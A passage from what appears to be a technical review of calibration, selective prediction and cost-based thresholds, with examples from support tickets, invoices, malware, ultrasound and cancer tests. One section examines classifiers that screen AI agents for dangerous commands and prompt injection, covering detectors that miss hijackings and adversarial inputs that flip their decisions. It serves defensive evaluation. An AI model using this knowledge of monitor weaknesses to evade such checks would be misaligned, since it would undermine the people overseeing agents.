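| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Software can use the model's top answer, or it can use the model's probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40. Answering 2 when the correct level is 3 has a cost of 2, and answering 3 when the correct level is 2 has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 for answering 2 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for answering 3, so level 3 has the lower expected cost even though level 2 is more probable.

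If the model is underconfident, answering 3 can be a mistake. If level 2 is right for 90% of such tickets, the average loss is 0.20 for answering 2 and 0.90 for answering 3.

The next table gives the costs per 10,000 tickets. The calibration column shows each model's ECE divided by the ECE expected from sampling noise, so lower is better.

| Model | Median accuracy | Calibration error | Cost of top answers | Cost with probabilities | Saving |
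|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 2.2 | 1,080 | 2,300 | −1,220 |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 2.8 | 4,780 | 7,960 | −3,180 |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 2.8 | 8,980 | 5,000 | 3,980 |
| Laya, typed decisions | 38.3% | 1.3 | 11,924 | 10,802 | 1,122 |
| Laya, English | 34.3% | 3.3 | 12,740 | 11,840 | 900 |
| Kev-0.8B | 28.2% | 2.7 | 13,580 | 9,860 | 3,720 |

Better-calibrated models did not save more. Kev-4B and Kev-9B have the same calibration error, but using the probabilities saves 3,980 with one and loses 3,180 with the other. The best-calibrated model, the typed-decisions version of Laya, saves 1,122, which could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for tickets that share a template.

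The saving depends heavily on how bad the top answers were. Always answering level 2 would cost 12,120, which is less than the cost of using the top answers of Kev-0.8B or the English Laya, so almost any hedging would have helped those two models. Jev's top answers were nearly always right or one level off, so hedging could lower its cost only slightly but could raise it a lot.

This saving is the value of using a model's probabilities instead of its top answer, though Sharma and colleagues call it the value of calibration. With perfectly calibrated probabilities, the cost rule could not do worse on average than the top answer, so Jev's loss of 1,220 is good evidence that miscalibration costs money. But a positive saving does not show that a model is calibrated. To isolate the effect of calibration, one would compare the cost rule's results on the same model before and after recalibration.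 Sharma and colleagues fitted a temperature for each question but did not report costs with the corrected probabilities.

The phishing test shows how underconfidence can lead a good classifier to make poor decisions. A missed attack costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, so the software should flag any email with a probability of attack above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's top answers missed eight attacks among 500 emails, for a total cost of 160. But the attack probabilities it gave legitimate mail were nearly all above 4.8%, so the cost rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails. The rule caught every attack, but only by flagging almost everything, and it raised 241 false alarms, for a cost of 241. The difference in cost could be due to chance, and on 3,000 fresh emails the loss came from a single template.

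### Questions with a known probability

If Jev gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and the label shows that the answer was wrong, that case alone doesn't show whether 0.70 was too high. Porcedda's dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, avoids this by including the information needed to calculate the exact probability in the input. In one problem, there are 800 objects called "zors" and 200 called "nifs", and the question is whether an object drawn at random is a zor, so the right probability is 0.8. Harder problems need conditional probabilities or Bayes' rule.

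The dataset contains 92 problems in 365 versions, which present each problem's numbers as counts, ratios, tables or prose. Porcedda put each version to Jev as a yes/no question, as a Choice between "True" and "False", and as a Score with ten degrees of truth. Each answer is an average over ten runs.

| Type of question | Average distance from the correct probability | Average change between versions of the same problem |
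|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Score (average level) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Choice, the best-calibrated type on the public datasets, is the worst here. When the statement was more likely true than false, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability, possibly because a Choice question in a labelled dataset has one right option, while here "True" is only the more likely option. Jev may be rating which option the evidence favours, and 800 zors out of 1,000 clearly favour "True". Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result is a reason not to read a Choice probability as the chance of an uncertain event.

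Sys1Cal-v1 is meant to test the full distribution as well as the top answer, but it does so only narrowly. With two options, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. The ten-level Score has a richer distribution, but Porcedda reduces it to an average. The test therefore shows that single probabilities can be far off in a two-way Choice, but not whether the lower-ranked options in a list of ten queues have sensible probabilities. The *TypedBench* tickets without an account type come closer to testing that, and Jev failed there as well.

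Porcedda suggests that Jev's Choice answers have a hidden third state, "uncertain", whose probability Jev divides between the other two. A formula based on this idea cuts the average Choice error from 0.24 to 0.12. The paper's headline improvement is a rise in the median score for closeness to the truth from 0.771 to 0.978, but these scores are not directly comparable. The higher score is for a range of probabilities, on average 0.29 wide, and a range gets full marks if the truth lies anywhere inside it. Porcedda also doesn't describe testing the formula on separate problems, so it may do worse on new ones.

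A constructed example in the paper shows how such errors could change an automated decision. It assigns a loss of 100 to an error, 45 to a referral and 0 to a correct decision, so the software acts on an answer only if its probability is above 0.55. Jev gives "True" a probability of 0.632, so the software acts on "True". When that probability is corrected to 0.400, "False" has a probability of 0.600 and the software acts on "False". If the software uses the whole range of probabilities for "True", from 0.400 to 0.767, and guards against the worst case, it makes a referral.

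### Probabilities that contradict each other

Li and colleagues tested Jev with 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. In 100 of them, for example, the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label X, they asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two, Y or Z. They also asked a Choice question with all three labels. Probability theory ties the ten answers together:

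| Rule | Average violation, Jev | Average violation, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| X and not X add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals Y plus Z | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| X has the same probability in a yes/no question and a Choice | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The Qwen figures use exact option probabilities. When Qwen wrote its probabilities in JSON instead, its violation of the first rule fell to 0.122, still about twice Jev's.

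Jev violated the first rule by more than 0.10 in 19% of the 480 pairs. Random variation between runs explains only about 0.013 of the average violation. Most of the rest comes from a bias toward yes on single labels. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, their probabilities should average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.38. Li and colleagues found this calibration error without using any ground-truth labels.

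Such a violation can change whether the software accepts a decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and Jev assigns a probability of 0.84 to "this ticket is about billing" but 0.22 to "this ticket is *not* about billing", which implies 0.78 for billing. The software would accept the ticket under the first wording and refer it under the second. The two probabilities sum to 1.06 instead of 1, and this difference of 0.06 is about the average in the study. Switching from a yes/no question to a Choice would, on average, move the probability even further.

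Jev gave both a statement and its opposite a probability above 0.50 in 31 of the 480 pairs, so with a threshold of 0.50 the software could act on both. High thresholds are safer, since the average violation was 0.018 where Jev's first answer was at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, compared with 0.142 where it was between 0.30 and 0.70.

Consistency alone is worth little, because a model that assigned a probability of one third to every label and two thirds to every negation would satisfy all of these rules without giving the user any information about the text. The test is useful because all the Jev calls together cost less than eight cents, and a company can run it on a new question before it has any labels.

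### Thresholds near 1

Rafe and Das found that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01. In Li and colleagues' tests, all 4,320 yes/no answers lay between 0.01 and 0.99. This hardly matters for a threshold of 0.80, but it matters a great deal when errors are expensive, because the cost ratio k rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1:

| Threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 |
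| 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.995 | 199 |

For any cost ratio above 49 and up to 99, the software accepts all the yes/no answers with a confidence of 0.99 and no others. Above 99 it accepts none, however good the model is. The answers at 0.99 might be right 99.9% of the time, and a company with enough labels could discover this and accept them all. But it could not separate the safest of them from the rest, because they all have the same confidence.

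The steps cause a similar problem for rare events. Suppose one crash report in 1,000 mentions a seizure. If the lowest possible answer is 0.01, adding up the probabilities over 500,000 reports gives at least 5,000 seizures, when the true number is 500. In the crash study, the lowest possible answer was higher than the true frequency of several events that Rafe and Das wanted to count.

Rafe and Das used 2,416 human judgements to recalibrate Jev's probabilities, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. They also asked two leading language models to state probabilities for the same reports. One also needed recalibration, while the other was already calibrated.

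## Command, prompt-injection and code checks: what the accepted decisions contain

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, reading documents and calling other programs. Developers can add a classifier to catch dangerous commands and prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent obey an attacker instead of its user. Selective accuracy gives equal weight to blocking a harmless command and allowing a dangerous one, although the first wastes a few minutes and the second can wipe a server.

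### Jev as a check on agents

techtrenches.dev, a technology blog, describes a test in which an engineer sent Jev about 22,500 requests from ten public datasets, for an estimated $2.19. One dataset was InjecAgent, which hides attackers' instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. The engineer took Jev's yes/no probability p and used the larger of p and 1 − p as its certainty. A threshold of 0.90 accepted 41.1% of 1,105 cases, or about 454, and Jev was right on all of them.

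At 95% confidence, 454 correct decisions in a row are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. This bound holds only if the threshold was fixed in advance and the cases are independent. Their independence is doubtful because InjecAgent builds its cases around only 17 user tools.

The number of harmless cases matters more, and the blog does not give it. *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, lists 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, 51 fewer than the engineer used. The standard cases all contain an attack, and the blog does not explain the other 51. If all 51 were harmless, a program that always answered "attack" would be right on 95% of the set. If Jev also accepted them at the same rate as the rest, only about 21 of its 454 accepted decisions concerned harmless text, and 21 correct answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 13%. If the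 set had no harmless cases, the program that always answers "attack" would match Jev's perfect score while deciding every case, not just the 454 that Jev accepted.

Prompt-injection detectors differ widely in how often they flag harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured these false alarms on text returned by agents' tools. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Because a task can involve several outputs, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks in the first benchmark. Two other detectors, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, flagged less than 1% of outputs in both benchmarks, a difference that a test containing only attacks would not show.

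The engineer also tested Jev on a hand-built set of 130 shell commands. Splitting one broad question into several narrow ones and combining the answers in code cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. If these are percentages of the harmless commands, the set must have contained 55 or 110 of them, and false positives fell from eight to one or from 16 to two. With one false positive in 55 commands, the true rate could still be about 8%.

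The blog does not report how many dangerous commands passed as safe, and splitting the question can increase that number. Suppose two narrow questions each catch 95% of dangerous commands, and their errors are independent. Code that blocks a command only when both answers are yes will raise fewer false alarms, but it will catch only about 90% of dangerous commands. The engineer also did not test the same setup with a conventional classifier or a language model restricted to the same answers, as the blog points out. The improvement may therefore come from how the engineer divided the question, and another model might have improved just as much.

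### When 99% accuracy misses most of the danger

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and the software handles them as follows:

| Command | Accepted as safe | Accepted as dangerous | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,900 | 10 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Dangerous | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The software accepts 9,000 decisions and gets 90 of them wrong, so its coverage is 90% and its selective accuracy is 99%. Yet it accepts 80 of the 100 dangerous commands as safe, which is a false-safe rate of 80%. Dangerous commands are so rare that missing most of them barely lowers accuracy, and a program that allowed every command would also be right 99% of the time.

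Good calibration would not expose the problem either. Of the 8,980 commands accepted as safe, 99.1% are harmless, so a classifier that gave each of them a confidence of 0.991 would be perfectly calibrated on them.

Whether this software is worth using depends on how much harm a missed danger does. If a correct decision earns 1 point, the allowed commands have a negative total once each dangerous one loses more than 8,900/80, or about 111, points. If each loses 1,000 points, the total is −71,100.

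The cost rule can handle this if each verdict has its own threshold. Suppose that allowing a dangerous command costs 99 and blocking a harmless one costs 4. The software should then allow a command if its probability of being dangerous is at most 0.01, block it if that probability is at least 0.80, and refer the rest. With a single certainty threshold of 0.90, like the one in the InjecAgent test, the software would allow commands with a probability of danger as high as 0.10.

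Calibration is valuable here because labels for dangerous cases are scarce. To show that the false-safe rate is at most 5%, a tester needs 59 dangerous commands, and the classifier must accept none of them as safe. Finding 59 in ordinary traffic means labelling about 5,900 commands. The tester can collect dangerous commands separately, but should then report results for each class, because overall accuracy would depend on how many were added.

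### Detectors that rank well but miss attacks

A fixed threshold can give a high false-safe rate even when the classifier ranks cases well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev on judging whether other AI systems had failed. One test used Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that includes attempts to make a model grant access without the right code. Jev separated successful hijackings from other cases with an AUROC of 0.953. But it gave successful hijackings a median probability of 0.40, so a threshold of 0.5 missed more than half of them, and F1 was 0.095.

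Jev's input did not include what the attacker typed, and "access granted" is a failure only if the attacker typed the wrong code. Adding the attacker's text raised F1 to 0.716 at the same threshold but lowered AUROC by 0.038. The text supplied a missing fact, but it also gave the attacker a way to influence the judge.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) fitted a threshold for each task and found accuracies of 87% to 99% on six security benchmarks. It calls this "calibrated accuracy", but accuracy at fitted thresholds is evidence of good ranking, as are its AUROCs of at least 0.95.

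The length of a document can make a fixed threshold unsuitable. Some detectors split a document into overlapping or adjacent windows and report the highest window score. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a document with 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found this effect in its own detector. At a threshold of 0.5, false alarms rose with document length, although the AUROC was still 0.998 for documents of 2,000 words. The paper concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold "measures threshold placement, not detection quality", and instead reports the share of attacks caught when 5% of harmless documents are flagged.

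An attacker can also search for errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Tang and Zheng review a study by Xu that tested optimised additions to the input. These additions should not have changed the answer, but they switched 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions to a wrong option, compared with 2.2% for neutral additions. After the optimised additions, 45% of the originally correct decisions gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. A bound computed from randomly sampled cases, such as the 0.7% for InjecAgent, does not cover inputs that an attacker has chosen to defeat the check.

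### Recalibrating models that check code

The same problem arises when software checks program code for security holes, because calling a vulnerable function safe is usually worse than sending a sound one for review. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested whether recalibration helps. They trained seven code models on two tasks:

- vulnerability detection, which labels C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean;
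- defect prediction, which sorts programs from a coding competition site into no defect, wrong output, timeout or runtime error.

The study compared 13 scores for deciding which answers to accept. Some, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two, come from a single set of probabilities. Others measure how much the answer varies when the model runs several times with random parts switched off, or across several separately trained models.

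Rathnasuriya and Yang recalibrated the scores on validation data using isotonic regression, Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers) and a form of temperature scaling. They measured the effect of each method on a separate test set. They measured selection with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which averages selective accuracy over all coverages and so is essentially one minus AURC.

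Recalibration sharply reduced the calibration error but barely changed selection. For CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, isotonic regression cut the ECE of an entropy score on vulnerability detection from 12.9% to 2.2%, while AUARC stayed near 0.754. On defect prediction, the ECE of the mutual information score fell from 72.1% to 0.1%, but its AUARC afterwards was only 0.77 to 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the best scores. A company that picked its score by ECE could end up with one of the worst for deciding what to automate.

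This matches the earlier proof, since Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order and isotonic regression can only add ties. Temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse. On vulnerability detection, it raised the ECE of CodeBERT's highest probability from 14.6% to 20.3%. This poor result may not apply to standard temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by the fitted temperature, because Rathnasuriya and Yang divided the finished score instead.

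Isotonic regression also produced what Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse, in which many different scores become one value. If 1,000 functions all end up with a confidence of 0.901 and the threshold is 0.900, the software accepts all of them. If a slightly different validation sample had given them 0.899, the software would have referred them all. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend reporting the share of cases in large buckets alongside the accuracy of the accepted decisions.

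They also recommend a false-safe rate for security tasks, but report none. Their results at full coverage show why it is needed. In vulnerability detection, StarCoder-3B classified 59.7% of functions correctly and had a recall of 40%. If "vulnerable" is the positive class, as is usual, accepting all of its answers would pass 60% of the vulnerable functions as clean, and about 40% of the functions it called clean would be vulnerable.

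Referring uncertain cases might not reduce these figures. If a model is most confident about functions that look clean, raising the threshold will leave mostly "clean" verdicts in the accepted set, including those on the vulnerable functions that look most innocent. An accuracy-rejection curve does not separate the two kinds of error, so it cannot show whether this happens. A second curve of the false-safe rate against coverage would show it.

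### Malware that no longer resembles the training data

Attackers change their software to avoid detection, so malware detectors are regularly used on files unlike those they were trained on. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) examines how to choose which of a detector's verdicts to accept under these conditions. The researchers trained models on EMBER, a large collection of Windows programs, and tested them on EMBER and two other collections. The hardest of the three, UCSB, consists mainly of packed malware, whose contents are compressed or disguised.

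Their selection method compares each new file with labelled examples of the class that the detector chose. If the file looks too unusual for that class, the software withholds the verdict, and an analyst can examine the file or another program can run it in isolation. An earlier version measured how unusual a file was from a single model's probability, whereas Yumlembam and colleagues used the uncertainty of several neural networks.

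They chose the threshold with the highest harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct verdicts accepted (c) and the share of wrong verdicts referred (w). The harmonic mean, 2cw/(c + w), is low whenever either rate is low. They would therefore choose a threshold that accepts 75% of correct verdicts and refers 75% of wrong ones, which scores 0.75, over one that accepts 95% and refers 40%, which scores 0.56.

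That preference rests on an unstated assumption about how the harm of an error compares with the benefit of a correct verdict. If 9,500 of 10,000 verdicts are correct, the second threshold refers 1,900 more correct verdicts than the first and avoids 175 more errors. It is therefore better only if the harm of an error is more than about 11 times the benefit of a correct verdict. With fewer errors in the data, this break-even ratio would be higher, but selecting by harmonic mean would give the same threshold. The harmonic mean also gives equal weight to malware accepted as harmless and a harmless program accepted as malware.

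On UCSB, the ensemble substantially reduced the rate of incorrect acceptances, from 22.8% to a still high 16%. This rate includes both missed malware and false alarms. The gain came from a different measure of uncertainty, so it is mainly evidence for better ranking under changed conditions.

Yumlembam and colleagues also report that recalibrating their models reduced the acceptance of wrong verdicts across several methods. This can be consistent with the code study, despite the apparent conflict, because recalibrating a yes/no probability can change both the verdicts and their ranking by certainty. Suppose a detector gives one file a malware probability of 0.12 and another 0.90. Its certainty is 0.88 that the first is harmless and 0.90 that the second is malware, so the second verdict ranks higher. If recalibration changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.80, the certainties become 0.96 and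 0.80, and the first verdict ranks higher even though the malware probabilities are still in the same order. A single threshold on certainty can therefore work better after recalibration, although fitting separate thresholds for "harmless" and "malware" verdicts would bring the same benefit.

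## Customer support, invoices and ultrasound: measuring value in costs

A threshold chosen by harmonic mean, like the one in the malware study, gives errors a weight that nobody states. In *On the Value of ML Models*, Casati, Noël and Yang (2021) proposed stating that weight and including it in the score. In nearly every business process they knew of, uncertain cases went down a safe default path, such as a transfer to a human agent, so they wanted researchers to compare classifiers by what each adds to the whole process.

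### The value of a support classifier

Their score is the average gain per case under the cost rule, where k is the cost ratio:

value = coverage × (selective accuracy − k × selective risk)

*Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same function and illustrates it with customer support. The software is meant to identify what a customer wants and start the matching automated process. If it can't, an agent has to step in, which costs money. If it misidentifies the request, it starts the wrong process, which is worse than needing an agent.

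Suppose k is 4 and the software handles all 1,000 requests, 85% of them correctly. Its value is 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 per request. If it refers the 300 requests it is least sure of and gets 95% of the rest right, its value rises to 0.70 × (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.525, about twice as much.

A value of zero means that the company would do just as well without the classifier, and a negative value means that it would do better without it. *TypedBench*, by contrast, measured what a model's probabilities add to its own top answers. Ordinary accuracy is the value at k = 0, where an error is no worse than a referral. At high k, accuracy can be a poor guide to value. Casati and colleagues note that a classifier with 1% accuracy can be worth more than one with 99%. At k = 200, for example, a classifier that is right 99% of the time is worth nothing if its confidences don't help separate right answers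 from wrong ones, because the company is better off referring every case. A classifier that is right 1% of the time is worth 0.01 if its confidences show exactly which answers are right.

Casati and colleagues also reached the earlier proof's result that an order-preserving recalibration adds no value once the company fits its threshold on labels. The value therefore measures calibration only when the company sets the threshold at k/(1 + k).

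### A leading model against logistic regression

Sayin and colleagues computed the value of published models on three tasks: detecting hate speech in tweets, detecting clickbait, and classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews. In the review task, the models were trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of another.

The description of the setup mentions thresholds fitted on validation data, but the results use a threshold of k/(1 + k). The large negative values confirm this, since a threshold fitted on labels could avoid them by referring every case, which earns zero.

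The table shows the value of two models on reviews of electronics. Multi-task tri-training, a neural method that ranked first in a public ranking for this task, classified 80.8% of the reviews correctly. Logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted word scores, classified 76.2% correctly. Sayin and colleagues recalibrated both with temperature scaling.

| k | Logistic regression | Tri-training | Logistic regression, recalibrated | Tri-training, recalibrated |
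|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.524 | 0.616 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.441 | 0.362 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.226 | 0.192 |
| 8 | 0.053 | −0.354 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.033 | −0.580 | 0.098 | 0 |

The more accurate model scores higher when errors carry a small penalty, but lower from k = 4 upwards. At k = 10 it trails by 0.613 before recalibration and by 0.098 afterwards, so miscalibration accounts for most of the gap. The rest could come from weaker ranking or from a temperature that fits badly on unfamiliar products. The recalibrated model's value of exactly zero suggests that it accepted no reviews at a threshold of 0.91. With a fitted threshold, it might have accepted some reviews and achieved a positive value. Sayin and colleagues remark that tuning the threshold seems to work better than calibration, but they report no results with fitted thresholds.

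Recalibration stopped one hate-speech model from losing value and made automation with the clickbait models more valuable. The hate-speech model was so overconfident that its value at k = 10 was −1.499. Recalibration raised this to zero, the same value the company would get by switching the model off. Among the clickbait models, the value of the most accurate one rose from 0.013 to 0.331 at k = 10. Another, lingNet, had a value of exactly zero at k = 8, presumably because its confidences were too low to clear the threshold, and recalibration raised its value to 0.173. But for logistic regression on book reviews, recalibration lowered the value at k = 8 from 0.022 to 0.010.

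Larger models did not always have higher value either. SieBERT, a language model with 355 million parameters, was right on 82.6% of the book reviews, and logistic regression on 70.4%. But at k = 10, SieBERT's value was −0.879, against 0.015 for logistic regression. Accepting every answer would have given SieBERT −0.914, so rejecting answers based on its confidence caught almost none of its errors. Sayin and colleagues attribute such results mainly to poor calibration. That is likely, but they did not recalibrate SieBERT, so the comparison cannot rule out poor ranking.

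All of these models are old (the most powerful was GPT-3), and their scores don't indicate how well current models would do. The results still clearly show that which model is better can depend on k, and the value function applies unchanged to any newer classifier.

### Automating invoices at Basware

Basware, a Finnish software company, extracts information from PDF invoices for its customers. For each invoice, its software decides whether to accept the extracted values or send the invoice to a person. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) presents a new confidence score for this decision that doesn't require changing the extraction system.

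That system is a committee of six image models. Each produces a heatmap showing where on the page a field, such as the total, is likely to be. An invoice qualifies for automation only if the system's confidence is high enough on five fields: invoice number, issue date, subtotal, tax and total. Basware relied mainly on the number of models that agreed, which can take only six values. A finer score based on the strength of the heatmaps was of poor quality.

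The new score takes three steps:

1. For each field, a small neural network compares the six heatmaps and condenses them into 24 numbers. Adding 27 summary statistics gives 51 numbers per field, or 255 per invoice.
2. A second model, built from many decision trees, uses these to predict whether all five fields are correct. Looking at the fields together matters because an odd invoice often causes several errors at once.
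3. Beta calibration, which fits a curve with three parameters, turns the prediction into a probability.

Kivimäki and colleagues used about 240,000 real single-page invoices. They trained the neural networks on 40% and the tree model on another 40%, fitted the calibration on 10%, and tested on the remaining 10%. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect invoices rose from 0.795 with the old heatmap-based score to 0.911. At the accuracy Basware requires in production, coverage rose from 65.6% to 73.2%.

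Their paper does not report the required accuracy or any costs, but the relative gain in value can still be calculated. When selective accuracy stays the same, value is proportional to coverage, so it rises by 73.2/65.6 − 1, or about 12%, for any k at which automation has positive value. The number of invoices that people have to inspect falls by 22%. These results come from stored invoices, and production relied mainly on the agreement count, so the gain in daily use could differ.

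Beta calibration brought the stated confidences very close to the actual accuracy, but the gain in coverage is evidence of better ranking, because the threshold was chosen by the accuracy it achieved. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that selection does not strictly require calibration. They value calibration because it makes the threshold easier to set and monitor, and because uncalibrated scores need a new threshold whenever the model is retrained or the invoices change. However, retraining or new kinds of invoice can also make a calibration curve inaccurate, and the experiment did not test how long this one would remain accurate.

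### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

The values treated as correct in the Basware data came from people, and some were wrong. The value function does not account for human mistakes, because it gives every referral a value of zero. If the reviewer is more likely to make mistakes on some cases than on others, the best share of cases to refer changes.

Suppose software and doctors examine the same 1,000 scans, sorted by the software's confidence into five groups of 200. The last column shows the overall accuracy if doctors handle that group and every group below it.

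| Group | Software right | Doctors right | Joint accuracy if referred from here down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (most confident) | 98% | 95% | 86.2% |
| B | 94% | 92% | 86.8% |
| C | 86% | 88% | 87.2% |
| D | 74% | 82% | 86.8% |
| E (least confident) | 58% | 74% | 85.2% |

The software alone is right on 82% of scans and the doctors alone on 86.2%. Together they reach 87.2% if the doctors take groups C to E. Referring group B to the doctors as well lowers the combined accuracy, even though they are more accurate than the software overall.

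If the software has probability m of being right on a case and the doctor has probability h, referring the case changes the expected number of correct decisions by h − m. This is positive only when the doctor is more likely to be right. Group E is hard for both, but the software's accuracy falls faster, so at some point the doctor becomes more likely to be right.

The doctor's time also has a price. In the cost rule, a correct automated decision earns 1 over a referral, which amounts to saying that the reviewer's time costs 1 and the reviewer is always right. An error is then 1 + k worse than a correct decision. If doctors err too, and their errors do the same harm as the software's, a referral is worth −(1 + k)(1 − h) on average. Accepting the software's decision is worth m − k(1 − m), so accepting is better when

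m ≥ h − 1/(1 + k)

With a perfect reviewer, h = 1 and the rule becomes the familiar k/(1 + k). At k = 9, a referral is worthwhile only if the doctor is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. In the table, only group E meets this condition. The company can get m from calibrated confidence but not h, so it also needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on the cases it sends them.

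*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) measures this effect on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and laboratory examination of the tissue supplied the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors assessed the images, half of them with more than five years' experience. About 14 doctors assessed each patient, so Konuk and colleagues could estimate how well doctors would have done on any case that the software referred.

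They compared seven versions of the same image network:

- the ordinary network;
- the network after temperature scaling;
- one that combines its answers to 128 altered copies of each image;
- one that runs repeatedly with random parts switched off;
- an ensemble of separate networks;
- a set of networks trained jointly to differ from each other;
- one that samples its weights from a distribution fitted during training.

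For each version, Konuk and colleagues lowered the coverage step by step, gave the referred patients to the doctors, and counted the classifier's and the doctors' errors together. An ordinary risk-coverage curve leaves out the doctors' errors, so it can make referring every patient look best. The joint curve had a "sweet spot", beyond which further referrals made the results worse, but its position varied widely between versions. On patients from familiar hospitals, joint F1 peaked at 95% coverage with temperature scaling and at 60% for the jointly trained networks.

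At a suitable coverage, every joint system did better than doctors or software alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, joint systems raised F1 by about 4% over both and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Konuk and colleagues reported each method with the uncertainty measure and coverage that suited it best. They also warn that a threshold fitted at one set of hospitals may not suit another. The software needed more help from doctors with images from unfamiliar hospitals and machines.

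No method was clearly the best. Averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, joint F1 on familiar hospitals ranged only from 0.776 to 0.788. Konuk and colleagues single out temperature scaling as the best support for doctors in that setting, but better calibration cannot be the reason, because the ECE was higher with temperature scaling (0.053) than without it (0.047). With 278 test patients, chance could explain the differences in both F1 and ECE.

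### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers had been scoring prediction models by their consequences since Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis*. Their starting point is the threshold probability t, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment or a further test. As in the cost rule, choosing t implies a cost ratio: the harm of one unnecessary biopsy is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of finding one cancer. At t = 0.20, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains in a 2008 paper by Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At t = 0.10 it is nine times as bad. Net benefit subtracts the weighted harms from the benefits:

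net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of patients with cancer whom the model sends for biopsy, FP is the number without cancer whom it sends, and n is the total number of patients. This formula is the value function of Casati and colleagues with k = t/(1 − t), where a biopsy corresponds to an accepted decision and no biopsy scores zero.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a test for aggressive prostate cancer as an example. Among men with a raised result on a first blood test, 10% have such a cancer. The second test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it sends 40 with cancer and 90 without for biopsy. At t = 0.10, its net benefit is 40/1,000 − (90/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.030. That is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with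 no unnecessary biopsies. The table compares it with two policies that need no test:

| Threshold t | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A patient who is very worried about cancer would do better to have the biopsy without the test. The test is the best policy for thresholds t between about 0.07 and 0.31. Patients and doctors differ in how they weigh the two harms, so the usual decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t.

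Net benefit also detects miscalibration, because the doctor compares the predicted risk directly with t. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction by 10. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and decline a biopsy he should have. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) recount a comparison of two real prostate models that shows the same danger. The model with the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither model was better than biopsying every man unless t was above 0.30, and few men would require a risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy. Both models also ranked patients poorly, so the example does not show how much of the failure came from miscalibration.

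### When nobody knows the costs

All of these measures depend on the cost of an error, which companies and hospitals rarely know. Sayin and colleagues reply that using accuracy instead merely sets k to zero, which is seldom realistic. In their experience, product managers never gave a wrong assessment the same weight as a correct one. Vickers and colleagues argue similarly in the 2019 guide that a predicted 40% risk of cancer can't help anyone decide on a biopsy unless someone can tell whether that risk is high enough to justify one.

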